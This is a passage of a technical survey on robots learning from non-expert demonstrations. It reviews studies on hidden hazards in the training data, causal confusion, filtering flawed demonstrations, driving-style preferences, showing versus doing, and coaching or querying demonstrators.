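| Number of runs | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 hazard never arises | Highest violation rate compatible with a clean record |
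|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

A hundred test runs without an accident can't rule out an accident rate of 3 per cent per trip. At that rate, a household robot that carries ten cups a day, one per trip, will have an accident about every three days.

The table's figures are optimistic because they are correct only if each demonstration is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will work in. Demonstrators may clear the work surface before they record, which makes hazards rarer in the data than at work. Demonstrations also come in clusters, with several recorded in the same place. Suppose one kitchen in 100 has a pan rack within reach of the robot's elbow. A hundred demonstrations in 100 different kitchens would have a 37 per cent chance of missing such a kitchen, but if ten people each recorded ten demonstrations at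 home, the chance would be 90 per cent.

Simulated violation rates may not carry over to a real robot, even though 3,000 runs are easy to do in a simulator. Peng and colleagues ran three policies in simulation and on a real arm, under twelve matched combinations of policy and conditions with 30 runs each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates, so the simulated rates were almost no help in predicting how often the real arm would break a rule.

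### What the demonstrator sees and the policy doesn't

Suppose a person stops a robot arm on one trip in ten because a toddler has come through the door, but its camera shows only the table. The recordings then contain stops without a visible cause. A policy that reproduces the frequency of these stops will stop on about a tenth of all trips, whether or not a toddler has come in. When one has, the policy will carry on about nine times out of ten, although the demonstrator stopped every time.

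*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* examines a milder mismatch of this kind. Participants steered a simulated five-fingered robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a tracking device, and had to put a mug in a box. They watched on a flat screen, where the robot hand hides whatever is behind it. The researchers compared this display with two others that replaced the hand with dots at the fingertips and finger joints. In one, all 11 dots were coloured and brightened near the mug. In the other, only the five dots on the thumb and index finger were coloured and brightened, and the rest were grey.

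Nineteen novices started, but one reached the 45-minute practice limit, leaving 18, six for each display. Each novice made 100 attempts of up to 19 seconds. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used only the ordinary display.

To compare the quality of the data separately from its quantity, the researchers drew 100 successful demonstrations at random from each group, trained a policy on them, and repeated this five times. They did this for two kinds of policy. One received a point cloud from a depth camera and the positions of the robot's wrist and finger joints. The other received only the positions of the 11 dots and of two points on the mug. The table gives success rates over 300 simulated runs with a 20-second limit. Some of the rates are calculated from differences reported in the paper.

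| Demonstrators and display | Success while demonstrating | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, ordinary hand | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots coloured | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index coloured | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, ordinary hand | 90% | 62% | 70% |

With the ordinary display, policies trained on the experts' demonstrations did about 14 points better than those trained on the novices', even though every demonstration used for training had succeeded. Removing failed demonstrations therefore doesn't remove everything a policy inherits from a novice. The experts were also more consistent from trial to trial, which may explain part of the difference.

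The ranking of the three novice groups depended on the policy's input. Demonstrations made with only the thumb and index finger coloured were the worst novice data for the policy that received the point cloud and the best for the policy that received dots. The researchers explain this by saying that people act on what they see, so a movement that is consistent with the dots on the screen can be inconsistent with the input of a policy that doesn't receive them. But the group that saw all the dots in colour was shown the same dots that the second policy received, and its data worked no better with that policy than with the first. The two policies also process their input with different kinds of network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a demonstration's value depends on the policy's input than of why it does.

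The groups were small, and novices' success rates with the ordinary display had a standard deviation of 26 points. The researchers ran no statistical tests between groups. The 11-point gain for the thumb-and-index data appeared in all five repetitions, but each repetition redrew demonstrations from the same six people, so it can't show that six other novices would produce the same ranking. The lead over the ordinary display was one point, or three runs in 300. That lead varied with the time limit: it was 14 points at 10 seconds and had disappeared by 30 seconds.

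On a physical robot, each policy got only 10 trials, after extra training on five demonstrations recorded there. The policies that used the point cloud succeeded in 5, 6 and 7 trials when trained on the three sets of novice data, and in 6 when trained on the experts' data. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 19 to 81 per cent, so these trials show that the policies can run on real hardware but not which data are better. None of the experiments measured safety. A run in which the hand slams into the box still counts as a success if the mug lands inside.

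### Cues that only coincide with the action

A policy can also have all the information it needs and use the wrong part of it, so giving it more information can make it worse. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this error *causal confusion*. In their best-known example, a driving policy can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out.

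*GABRIL* (2025) explains that behaviour cloning has no mechanism to make a policy rely on the causes of an action rather than on features that merely accompany it. If a policy relies on those features, the mistake is invisible as long as they occur together with the causes, which they may do in every recording from the same table.

*CUPID* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both methods equally often, but each was more common against a particular background colour. The trained policy succeeded in only 44 per cent of runs. Because of causal confusion, it often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even with another book on top, and that book fell.

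*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports a similar failure with a two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other. The robot's performance dropped sharply after a mild change in the surroundings, because it had learned to base its actions partly on them instead of only on the cube.

Both problems have remedies. An algorithm traced the failures with the books to demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84 per cent. *GABRIL* uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze, on the assumption that people look at what matters for their next action. Gaze is a doubtful guide to what lay operators overlook, however, because someone who never glances at the shelf behind the robot would train the policy to disregard it too.

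### Sifting the good from the bad

If recordings are of mixed quality, the obvious response is to throw out the worst. Sojib and colleagues argue that this wastes data, because a person may fumble the coffee pod but close the lid perfectly well. Their algorithm, GiB, therefore removes segments:

1. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations and learns a weight for each one. A demonstration whose actions, path or end point differ from the majority's increases the training loss, so its weight falls towards zero.
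2. A script divides every demonstration into subtasks, for instance wherever the gripper opens.
3. For each subtask, the algorithm calculates the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the image and position features $z$ in the demonstrations with high weights.
4. It measures how far each segment lies from that average, relative to the normal spread, using the *Mahalanobis distance*
$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$
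5. It removes a set number of segments with the largest average distances. The rest can train any policy.

In simulation, the researchers mixed 20 or 30 lay demonstrations per task with 30 or 40 from an expert, who was one of the authors. They compared GiB with several other filters:

| Training data | Simulation, average of four tasks | Real robot, whole task |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 65% | 15% |
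| Known bad demonstrations removed | 71% | 15% |
| BED (removes whole inconsistent demonstrations) | 71% | 45% |
| DemInf (estimates quality from mutual information) | 69% | 40% |
| LOF (a general outlier detector) | 68% | 28% |
| GiB (removes segments) | 73% | 70% |

Another method, S2I, did much worse, succeeding in 39 per cent of trials in simulation and none on the real robot. The researchers suspect that inaccurate camera calibration caused the real-robot failures. In simulation, removing segments was only about two percentage points better than removing whole demonstrations.

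The gain on the real robot is much larger, but none of the demonstrations behind it came from lay operators. Two of the researchers recorded all 60, 40 good ones and 20 imitating common user errors, because they judged it too risky to collect flawed demonstrations from lay users on a real arm. *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, a poster from the same group (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025), makes the same point as Fang and colleagues, that lay users' errors differ from artificially added noise. Imitated errors are presumably closer to lay users' errors than noise is, but they can include only errors the researchers already know about.

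The real-robot figures are also puzzling. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations gave 15 per cent, no better than training on all the demonstrations, whereas BED, which also removes whole demonstrations, gave 45 per cent. Either some of the bad demonstrations were useful or results vary considerably between training runs.

Other filters from 2026 score demonstrations by how the arm moves. *Learning from the Best* (2026) keeps the smoothest demonstrations, using a measure from rehabilitation science. In one simulated task, a policy trained on 50 selected demonstrations had a 16 per cent higher success rate than one trained on all 300. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses the frequencies in a movement to find the inefficient control typical of non-experts, but does not claim to capture every aspect of quality.

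*Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead estimates how much each recorded action affects the trained policy. It reports success rates up to 23 per cent higher in simulation and 30 per cent higher on a real robot than with filters based on states and actions. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether filters find the demonstrations that harm a policy or only those that look unusual. It concludes that scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that harm the policy.

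### Can a filter find a hazard that everyone ignored?

Suppose every demonstrator lets the robot's elbow sweep over a shelf of glasses, and nothing falls during recording. All of these demonstrations will pass a smoothness check if the arm moved smoothly. A filter that estimates each demonstration's effect on performance will detect the hazard only if the performance test counts broken glasses. *CUPID*'s algorithm could trace the falling book to particular demonstrations because a falling book counted as a task failure.

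Filters that compare demonstrations with one another can miss a hazard and also discard the demonstrations that avoid it. GiB assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and Sojib and colleagues say that if they don't, the algorithm is likely to learn the undesirable behaviour. Suppose ten people demonstrate carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. Nine keep an average of 10 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 2, and the tenth notices the danger and keeps 30 centimetres away. If distance were the only feature and the filter took the nine as its standard, the careful demonstration would be ten standard deviations from the average, and the filter would discard it first. The demonstration by the one person who stopped for the toddler would also count as inconsistent.

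GiB uses learned features of images and positions instead of a single distance, and it can accept more than one valid way of doing a task. In one test, demonstrators picked up a pot by either its left or its right handle, and GiB's first stage classed both methods as valid. But each handle accounted for a third of the demonstrations, and a precaution that only one person takes may not appear nearly as often.

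The filter in *OopsieVerse* does catch shared mistakes, because it discards any recording in which a tracked object lost health, even if every other recording shows the same damage. The damage limits don't come from the demonstrations. Somebody had to specify how much force, heat or water each object tolerates, and the filter can't detect damage that the simulator doesn't model.

### Robots that outperform their teachers

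A learned policy need not inherit its demonstrator's faults. T-REX, published in 2019, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher scores, usually by treating each ranking of two trajectories as a noisily rational choice. A robot that maximises this reward can continue the trend and do better than the best demonstration. T-REX's successor, D-REX, produces the ranking automatically by adding increasing noise to a cloned policy and assuming that more noise makes the behaviour worse.

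Continuing a trend is safe only if the ranking reflects everything that matters. Suppose someone ranks three trips with the coffee by speed. The trips take 12, 11 and 10 seconds and pass the laptop at 30, 25 and 20 centimetres. A reward for getting close to the laptop fits this ranking as well as a reward for speed, so the robot might go closer than any of the demonstrators did.

*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who know what to do but have a poor interface. They used a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so their demonstrations were slow and angular. A policy cloned from these demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while the paper's new method took 12 seconds.

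The method learns only how close each state is to the goal, not how the person moved. A state recorded $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value $\delta^k$, with $\delta$ a little below 1. If $\delta$ is 0.95, a state 20 steps from the end has a value of 0.36, and a state 10 steps from the end has a value of 0.60. The robot then explores in simulation and receives a reward for every increase in value. States that no demonstrator visited get values interpolated between the more reliable ones before and after them on the robot's own path, so the robot can discover shortcuts. In a small grid world where the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and went round the edge, the robot learned to cut straight across the middle.

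That shortcut is an improvement only if the middle is safe. Methods that infer constraints from detours would treat the demonstrator's longer route as evidence of a hazard in the middle, while Li and colleagues' method treats it as a side effect of the controls. With a lay operator and an awkward joystick, both explanations are plausible, and the recording is the same either way. If the robot's policy is based on the wrong one, the robot will either avoid harmless space or drive through a hazard.

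Speed raises a similar problem. In some of their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues limited the demonstrator's movements to a tenth or less of the robot's range, to represent people who keep a robot slow for safety and reliability. The learned policy can exceed that limit, and its reward depends only on progress towards the goal. Methods of this kind can remove a demonstrator's clumsiness and slowness, but they may also remove precautions the demonstrator took, and they can't add any that the demonstrations lacked.

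Robots can also become safer than their demonstrators if somebody else defines what counts as damage. Balaji and colleagues started with a policy trained on 50 recordings of a robot moving a cup of water, half of them unsafe, and trained it further by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for damage. The share of runs it completed safely rose from 20 to 100 per cent. With the cereal box and the bottles, the same penalty and a different training method raised the share only from 13 to 33 per cent.

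## Experiments on what people do, show and want

Clumsiness is only one reason a recording can misrepresent what someone wants. Driving is useful for studying other reasons because most drivers have years of practice. If an accurate record of people's behaviour were enough to show what they want, drivers should be happiest in a car that copies their own driving. Several research groups have put people in such a car without telling them whose driving it copied.

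### Riding in a copy of yourself

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recruited 15 students. Each student first drove a simulated 9.6-mile course with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date, they rode as passengers through four traffic situations, such as a lane change behind a slowing car. They experienced each situation four times in random order: in a replay of their own driving, in another participant's style, and in an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

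Each style received a defensiveness score based on features such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and how early the driver braked. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own, but the difference was significant on only two of the four stretches. On another stretch, several participants had left more room than even the defensive car, and people on average preferred a bolder style than their own. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one stretch.

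Many participants also misidentified their own driving style. Depending on the stretch of road, between 46 and 67 per cent did so, while between 80 and 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to their own. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, but the car was replaying their own driving. What people mean when they tell a car to "drive like me" may therefore differ from what they demonstrate.

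The study was small, and its main test treated the ratings from 15 people as about 60 independent observations, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The replays also included mistakes that people made with unfamiliar pedals, so people may have disliked those mistakes rather than their own style.

A later study used a better simulator. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, put people in a car cabin on a moving platform and drove them along rural roads in four styles of steering. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 gave these average ratings, where higher is better:

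| Steering style | Satisfaction | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Replay of the participant's own driving | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Sporty | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The passive style cut corners less and moved farther from oncoming traffic. Only 18 per cent of participants clearly recognised the replay of their own driving. The sporty style scored below the replay, so participants weren't simply choosing smoother driving over human imperfections.

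### Contrary results and recent work

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Haselberger and colleagues cite four studies in which people preferred their own style and call the findings inconclusive. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, instead describe the research as converging on the view that a car that mimics its driver gives a better experience. Age may explain some of the conflict. Hartwich and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than their own. Perhaps older people drive slowly because they have to, and would be happy to go faster when they aren't driving.

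In a study reported by Insurance Journal (2021), most people wanted a car that drives as they do, only less aggressively. On this view, a demonstration is a useful starting point but needs correction. *MAVERIC* (2023) applies this idea in a driving system that learns the user's style and then shifts it. *STAGE* (2026) still says that a car's driving should closely resemble its user's, although it adds a slider for aggressiveness.

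The newest experiments measure what people choose while the car is driving. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, participants often preferred the automated car to drive more slowly and keep larger following distances than they did when driving manually. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had 43 people use a speed controller on a simulated country road. Whenever someone pressed a pedal to override it, the software averaged their speed with its own planned speed and used the result on the next drive.

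Forty of the 43 participants rated the adapted speeds higher than the original ones, and the share of time they spent overriding the controller fell from 55 to 23 per cent. Everyone tried the original version first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The software also learned from accidental presses, which people found hard to undo. Unlike the original, the adapted controller could exceed the legal speed limit if its driver had done so before.

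I think the evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that people always want what they do, but it is too mixed to support a fixed correction, such as adding 20 per cent to every distance a person demonstrates.

### Doing and showing

Someone who teaches a robot knows that it will learn from what they do, unlike participants in the driving studies, who were just driving. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether this knowledge changes people's behaviour. Sixty online participants moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. The researchers promised some a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching their moves.

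Suppose a person's goal is in the top right corner and another possible goal is in the bottom right. Going right and then up is as short as going up and then right, but if the person goes right first, an observer can't tell which goal they want until they turn upwards. People who were demonstrating the task went up first on 60% of trials, compared with 35% for people who were just doing it.

A second experiment used coloured tiles, and each colour was either safe or deducted two points. People who were doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who were showing it walked over several safe colours and often returned to places they had already visited, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.1 times in the other group. They won as many points, because extra steps did not lose points in this game. Extra movements with a stiff robot arm take effort, so people may make fewer of them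 when showing a task that way. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, learned the values of the tiles more accurately from people who were showing it.

Showing can mislead other algorithms, though. If a teacher takes a detour to show that purple tiles are safe, a method that infers danger from detours will classify the direct route as dangerous.

Ho and colleagues model a teacher who reasons about what a learner will infer. The learner starts from the probability $P_{\text{do}}(\tau|R)$ that someone with reward function $R$ would produce trajectory $\tau$ if they were just doing the task, and works backwards to the reward:

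$$P_{\text{learn}}(R|\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(\tau|R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(\tau|R')\,P(R')}.$$

The teacher then favours trajectories that would lead this learner to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau|R) \propto P_{\text{learn}}(R|\tau)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses how strongly the teacher favours the most telling trajectory.

In the coffee and laptop example, suppose that people who care about the laptop pass it at 25 or 50 centimetres equally often when they are just carrying coffee, while people who don't care always pass at 25 because that path is shorter. A learner that starts with even odds will assign a probability of 1 to the person caring after a trip at 50 centimetres, and one third after a trip at 25. A teacher who cares and foresees this chooses 50 centimetres 75 per cent of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 90 per cent with $\alpha = 2$.

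### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

A robot designed to account for people exaggerating when they teach could learn more from each demonstration. After a trip at 25 centimetres, it could infer that a teacher who cared about the laptop would probably have avoided it more obviously. With $\alpha = 2$, it would estimate the probability that the person cares at 9 per cent instead of 33. After a second such trip, the estimate would be 1 per cent instead of 20.

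This inference goes badly wrong if the person was only trying to get the coffee across. Someone who cares about the laptop but isn't teaching has a one in four chance of passing at 25 centimetres twice in a row, and the robot will then be 99 per cent sure that they don't care. The opposite mistake is milder in this example. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just doing the task will draw weaker conclusions than it could, but it will still infer from an exaggerated detour that the person cares.

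Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this. They call a person who is just doing the task *literal* and one who is teaching *pedagogic*, and use the same words for robots that expect one or the other. Write $U(H,R)$ for how well the person and the robot do together, with the subscripts $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P).$$

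The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because, by assumption, a literal robot does at least as well with someone who is teaching as with someone who isn't. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

The theorem ranks final results, which is slightly different from ranking how much damage each mistake does. A teacher's demonstrations contain more information to begin with, so a literal robot could fail to use much of it and still end with the better result.

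Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the recordings from the tile experiment. As predicted, pairing the pedagogic robot with people who weren't teaching was the worse mismatch. But even with people asked to teach, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one (it did slightly worse, but the difference wasn't significant). One reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

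Human observers get most of the benefit of showing without being told that the demonstrator is showing. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the tile recordings and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

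It is safer to assume by default that lay operators are just doing the task. A robot shouldn't treat the lack of an exaggerated detour as evidence that there is no hazard, especially if nobody told the operator that detours are informative.

### What a shortcut can mean

Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a full cup of coffee over the corner of a laptop's keyboard on every trip. They may have decided that the time saved is worth the risk. They may have carried drinks that way for years without thinking about it. Or they may not have noticed that the cup passes over the keyboard. The first case is the only one in which they have expressed a preference that the robot should follow. The driving studies suggest that habit is a serious possibility, since many people didn't recognise their own driving and liked it less than the alternatives.

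The person may also accept the risk only while they are in control. Basu and colleagues cite Horswill and McKenna's finding that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else is driving. Someone with both hands on a robot arm can stop it if the cup starts to tip, so they may be willing to guide it closer to the laptop than they would want it to pass when they are in another room.

People can take deliberate risks when they demonstrate a task to teach it. A further experiment in *Communication in Action* included tiles from which people could try to jump over dangerous ones, although the jumps sometimes failed. Demonstrators therefore had a reason to attempt a risky jump they didn't need, because it would show an observer what the tile was for. A policy that copies their actions would learn to take the same risk even when nobody is watching.

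### Risks to people who gave no demonstration

Even a deliberate, well-informed preference establishes only what the demonstrator is willing to accept. Suppose a shortcut behind a colleague's chair saves a second, worth 1 point to the person carrying the coffee, and adds a one in 1,000 chance of a spill. If the coffee spills, the carrier loses 100 points mopping up, an average of 0.1 points per trip, and the colleague loses 5,000 points from a burn, an average of 5 per trip. The shortcut is bad for the two of them together, but a carrier who counts the colleague's burn at a tenth of its value will still take it, because 0.1 plus 0.5 is less than 1. From enough good demonstrations, IRL could learn how much the carrier cares about the colleague's burn, but not how much the colleague cares about it.

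Milli and Dragan's theorem has the same limitation, since $U$ is a payoff that the person and the robot share. The satisfaction scores from the adaptive speed controller have it too, because only the people in the car filled in the questionnaire, although part of the simulated route ran through a village with a 50 km/h limit.

Other road users have opinions about how automated cars drive. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove alongside simulated automated cars. Seven of 13 said they had reacted cautiously, and five said they had taken the initiative. One participant called the automated cars aggressive and reckless, and let them go ahead. Passengers' interests can also conflict with those of other road users. One expert who responded in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous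 Everyday Scenarios* (2025) advised against giving way unnecessarily if it would confuse or unsettle the passengers, while staying attentive to what other road users need.

### When demonstrators disagree

Collecting demonstrations from many people may not solve this, even though some will be more careful than others. On one stretch of the course that Basu and colleagues used, several students followed the car in front more closely than the deliberately aggressive car did, and several stayed farther back than the defensive one. But following distance is only an indirect measure of the risk a driver accepts, because a short gap may mean that the driver tolerates more danger, trusts their own reactions or misjudges the distance.

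The effect of disagreement between demonstrators depends on how the algorithm combines their demonstrations. Fitting one reward function to everybody will produce a compromise between bold and careful drivers, which may suit neither. Treating every demonstrated state as safe is worse, because the boldest driver then sets the limit.

Suppose the gaps that drivers keep follow a bell curve with an average of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of half a second. The shortest gap will average about 1.2 seconds among ten drivers and about 0.75 seconds among a hundred. Adding demonstrators therefore makes a limit learned from the shortest gap less cautious, even if most of them would refuse to ride in a car that followed that closely.

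## Experiments that train, question or supplement the demonstrator

Many people in these experiments had little idea what the robot needed from them. For example, the 27 who taught a robot to press buttons got no advice on how to teach. Their demonstrations may have been poor because of how the researchers asked for them. If so, coaching, better questions or another source of information should help.

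The help a demonstrator needs to show safe behaviour depends on why they left a hazard out. Someone who knows that coffee ruins laptops may fail to show it because they are busy keeping the cup upright, and they only need a reminder. Someone who hasn't noticed the shelf of glasses behind the robot's elbow needs to be told it is there.

### Showing people what the robot has learned

Teachers who can't see what a robot has learned have to guess when to stop. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) define two problems that can result. *Undemonstrated states* are parts of the task that the robot still can't do when the teacher has finished. *Ambiguous demonstrations* add little or nothing to what the robot has learned, usually because they resemble earlier ones. Sena and Howard also measure teaching efficiency, the share of the task the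 robot has learned divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot can pick plants from 90 of the 100 places in a tray after six demonstrations, the teacher's efficiency is 0.9/6, or 15 per cent.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small arm through a maze with two obstacles. In one round they got no feedback. In another, a screen showed the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, with those that reached the goal safely in green and the rest in red. Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without feedback and 13.4 per cent with it. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180 per cent, but the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of 76 per cent. They don't mention varying the order of the rounds, so practice may account for part of the increase.

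The program can warn a teacher of a collision they hadn't foreseen by showing a red line, but only if the obstacle is on its map. It would still show a path through an unmapped hazard in green.

The second experiment took place at a plant producer, with 36 workers who knew how to sort plants but had no background in robotics. They taught a larger arm to pick plants from a tray and drop them in a bin. The workers, in four groups of nine, taught the task three times for up to 15 minutes.

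| Feedback during teaching | Average efficiency | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 499 | 54 |
| Robot repeats the latest demonstration | 14% | 619 | 51 |
| Robot tries the four corners and the centre | 24% | 827 | 6 |
| Teacher chooses what the robot tries | 15% | 485 | 39 |

Testing the corners and centre almost eliminated ambiguous demonstrations but left the most gaps in coverage. If the counts cover all three sessions, these robots couldn't handle 827 of 2,700 plant positions, or 31 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without feedback. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so the five attempts after each demonstration took about two minutes of a 15-minute session. The efficiency score still gives this method an advantage because it divides by the number of demonstrations. Coverage would matter more than efficiency on a task where a gap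 could cause an accident.

By design, the score also excludes what the robot learns to do outside the task. Sena and Howard argue that it does no harm if a robot trained to pick plants from a tray can also pick plants beside it. That is reasonable for plants, but the score would be just as high if the robot grabbed a worker's hand beside the tray.

### Machine teaching

A machine learning algorithm starts with examples and works out a rule. *Machine teaching* goes the other way: it starts with the rule and works out which examples would teach it best to a particular learner. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that describe the target skill, $D$ a set of demonstrations, and $A$ the robot's learning algorithm. The machine teacher solves

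$$\min_D \lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\theta = A(D),\quad |D| \le N,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is what the robot learns and $N$ is the number of examples allowed.

Suppose the robot has to learn a straight line from two points, and each point may be one unit too high or too low. The slope could be wrong by up to 1 if the points are 2 units apart, but only by up to 0.1 if they are 20 units apart. A machine teacher would therefore choose points far apart, which a novice might not think to do.

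In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) turned this idea into a score for human teachers. Their 32 participants taught a simulated pendulum by choosing two states, each an angle and a speed, and the program supplied the right torque for both. The score was $100\,|\sin\omega|$, where $\omega$ is the angle between the two states' feature vectors. Two similar states whose vectors are 10 degrees apart score 17, and two whose vectors are at right angles score 100.

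People who saw their scores chose more informative states than the control group. After the scores disappeared, they did no better than the control group on the skill they had practised but did better on a different one. It would be odd for coaching to carry over to a new skill without lasting on the old one, so chance may explain part of this pattern. Aoyama and Howard report that the robot's error fell by up to 66.5 per cent, but the difference in error between the groups was not statistically significant, even during coaching.

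Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, coached people on actions instead. A program chose the states, and participants drew an arrow for the force or movement the robot should use in each. The coached group then saw a second arrow showing the correct answer. The control group gave the same number of demonstrations without seeing the correct answers. Both groups saw the robot perform what it had learned. One experiment used a simulated arm and the other a small real one. Each had 32 participants with no professional background in robotics, randomly assigned to the two groups.

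Participants practised teaching the robot to move to a point, and the researchers later tested them on teaching it to move to a line. The table shows how much the coached groups reduced the robot's error, measured as the distance between the learned and intended $\theta$.

| Skill and time of measurement | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Practised skill, last round of coaching | 69% | 88% |
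| Practised skill, after coaching | 51% | about 76% |
| New skill, after coaching | 50% | 77% |

Zhu and colleagues report average improvements of 78.83 per cent for the practised skill and 63.69 per cent for the new one. These match the averages of the first and last rows of the table, so the first figure describes people who could still see the correct arrows. Once the arrows had gone, the average improvement was about 64 per cent for both skills (the 76 per cent in the table is calculated from the changes in error that the paper reports). That is still a large gain, and the control groups showed no comparable one. The researchers report no test on a later day.

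The coached participants seem to have learned mainly how strongly the robot responds. In the early rounds, both groups tended to draw long arrows towards the target. Most of the control group then varied the direction of their arrows but not the length. The right length for one skill is a useful guide to the right length for a similar skill on the same robot, which would help explain why the coaching carried over.

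This kind of coaching improves a person's skill with the robot but not their knowledge of hazards. The program can draw the correct arrow only because somebody has already specified the correct motion, and if that motion passes over a laptop, people will learn to demonstrate passing over laptops. Aoyama and Howard's score doesn't require a correct motion to be specified, because it depends only on which states the person chooses. It could lead someone to a part of the workspace they had neglected, where they might notice a hazard, but it wouldn't identify the hazard for them.

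Coaching might also teach people to look for hazards. Someone who has seen where a robot's elbow goes in ten kitchens might check behind it in the eleventh. None of these experiments tested this.

### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues leave the teacher untrained and have the robot ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. They call the method Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). It works as follows:

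1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who attended to the feature and others who ignored it. This is necessary because a normal amount of variation for one feature may be unusually large for another.
3. It calculates which features the person most probably neglected. With four features, there are 16 possible combinations.
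4. It names the neglected feature, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.
5. It learns one reward function from the old and new demonstrations, but gives them different weights. It assumes that the person attended to everything except the named feature the first time, and only to the named feature the second time.

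The question can distinguish inattention from indifference because it changes only the person's attention. In the earlier example, an inattentive person with a strong concern for the laptop and an attentive person with hardly any both took the far path on 73 per cent of trips. If a question raises the first person's attention $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1, they will take the far path on 99 per cent of trips, while the second person, who was already attentive, will stay at 73 per cent.

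Simulated people who had ignored one or two features in ten demonstrations gave up to five more demonstrations. ASQ generally recovered their preferences better than asking about random features did. The simulated people attended to exactly what the robot asked about.

In the user study, 12 people with moderate robot experience guided a real arm carrying a mug. Each person tried three conditions, and the researchers repeated the four objectives before each one. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task using what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers chose that feature, so the explanation was always correct and the study did not test whether ASQ can detect what real people neglect.

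The researchers combined each person's new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward improved. Naming the feature improved it by 0.021, while unguided demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 and demonstrations given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but they are small if the scale is the one used in simulation, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available trajectories.

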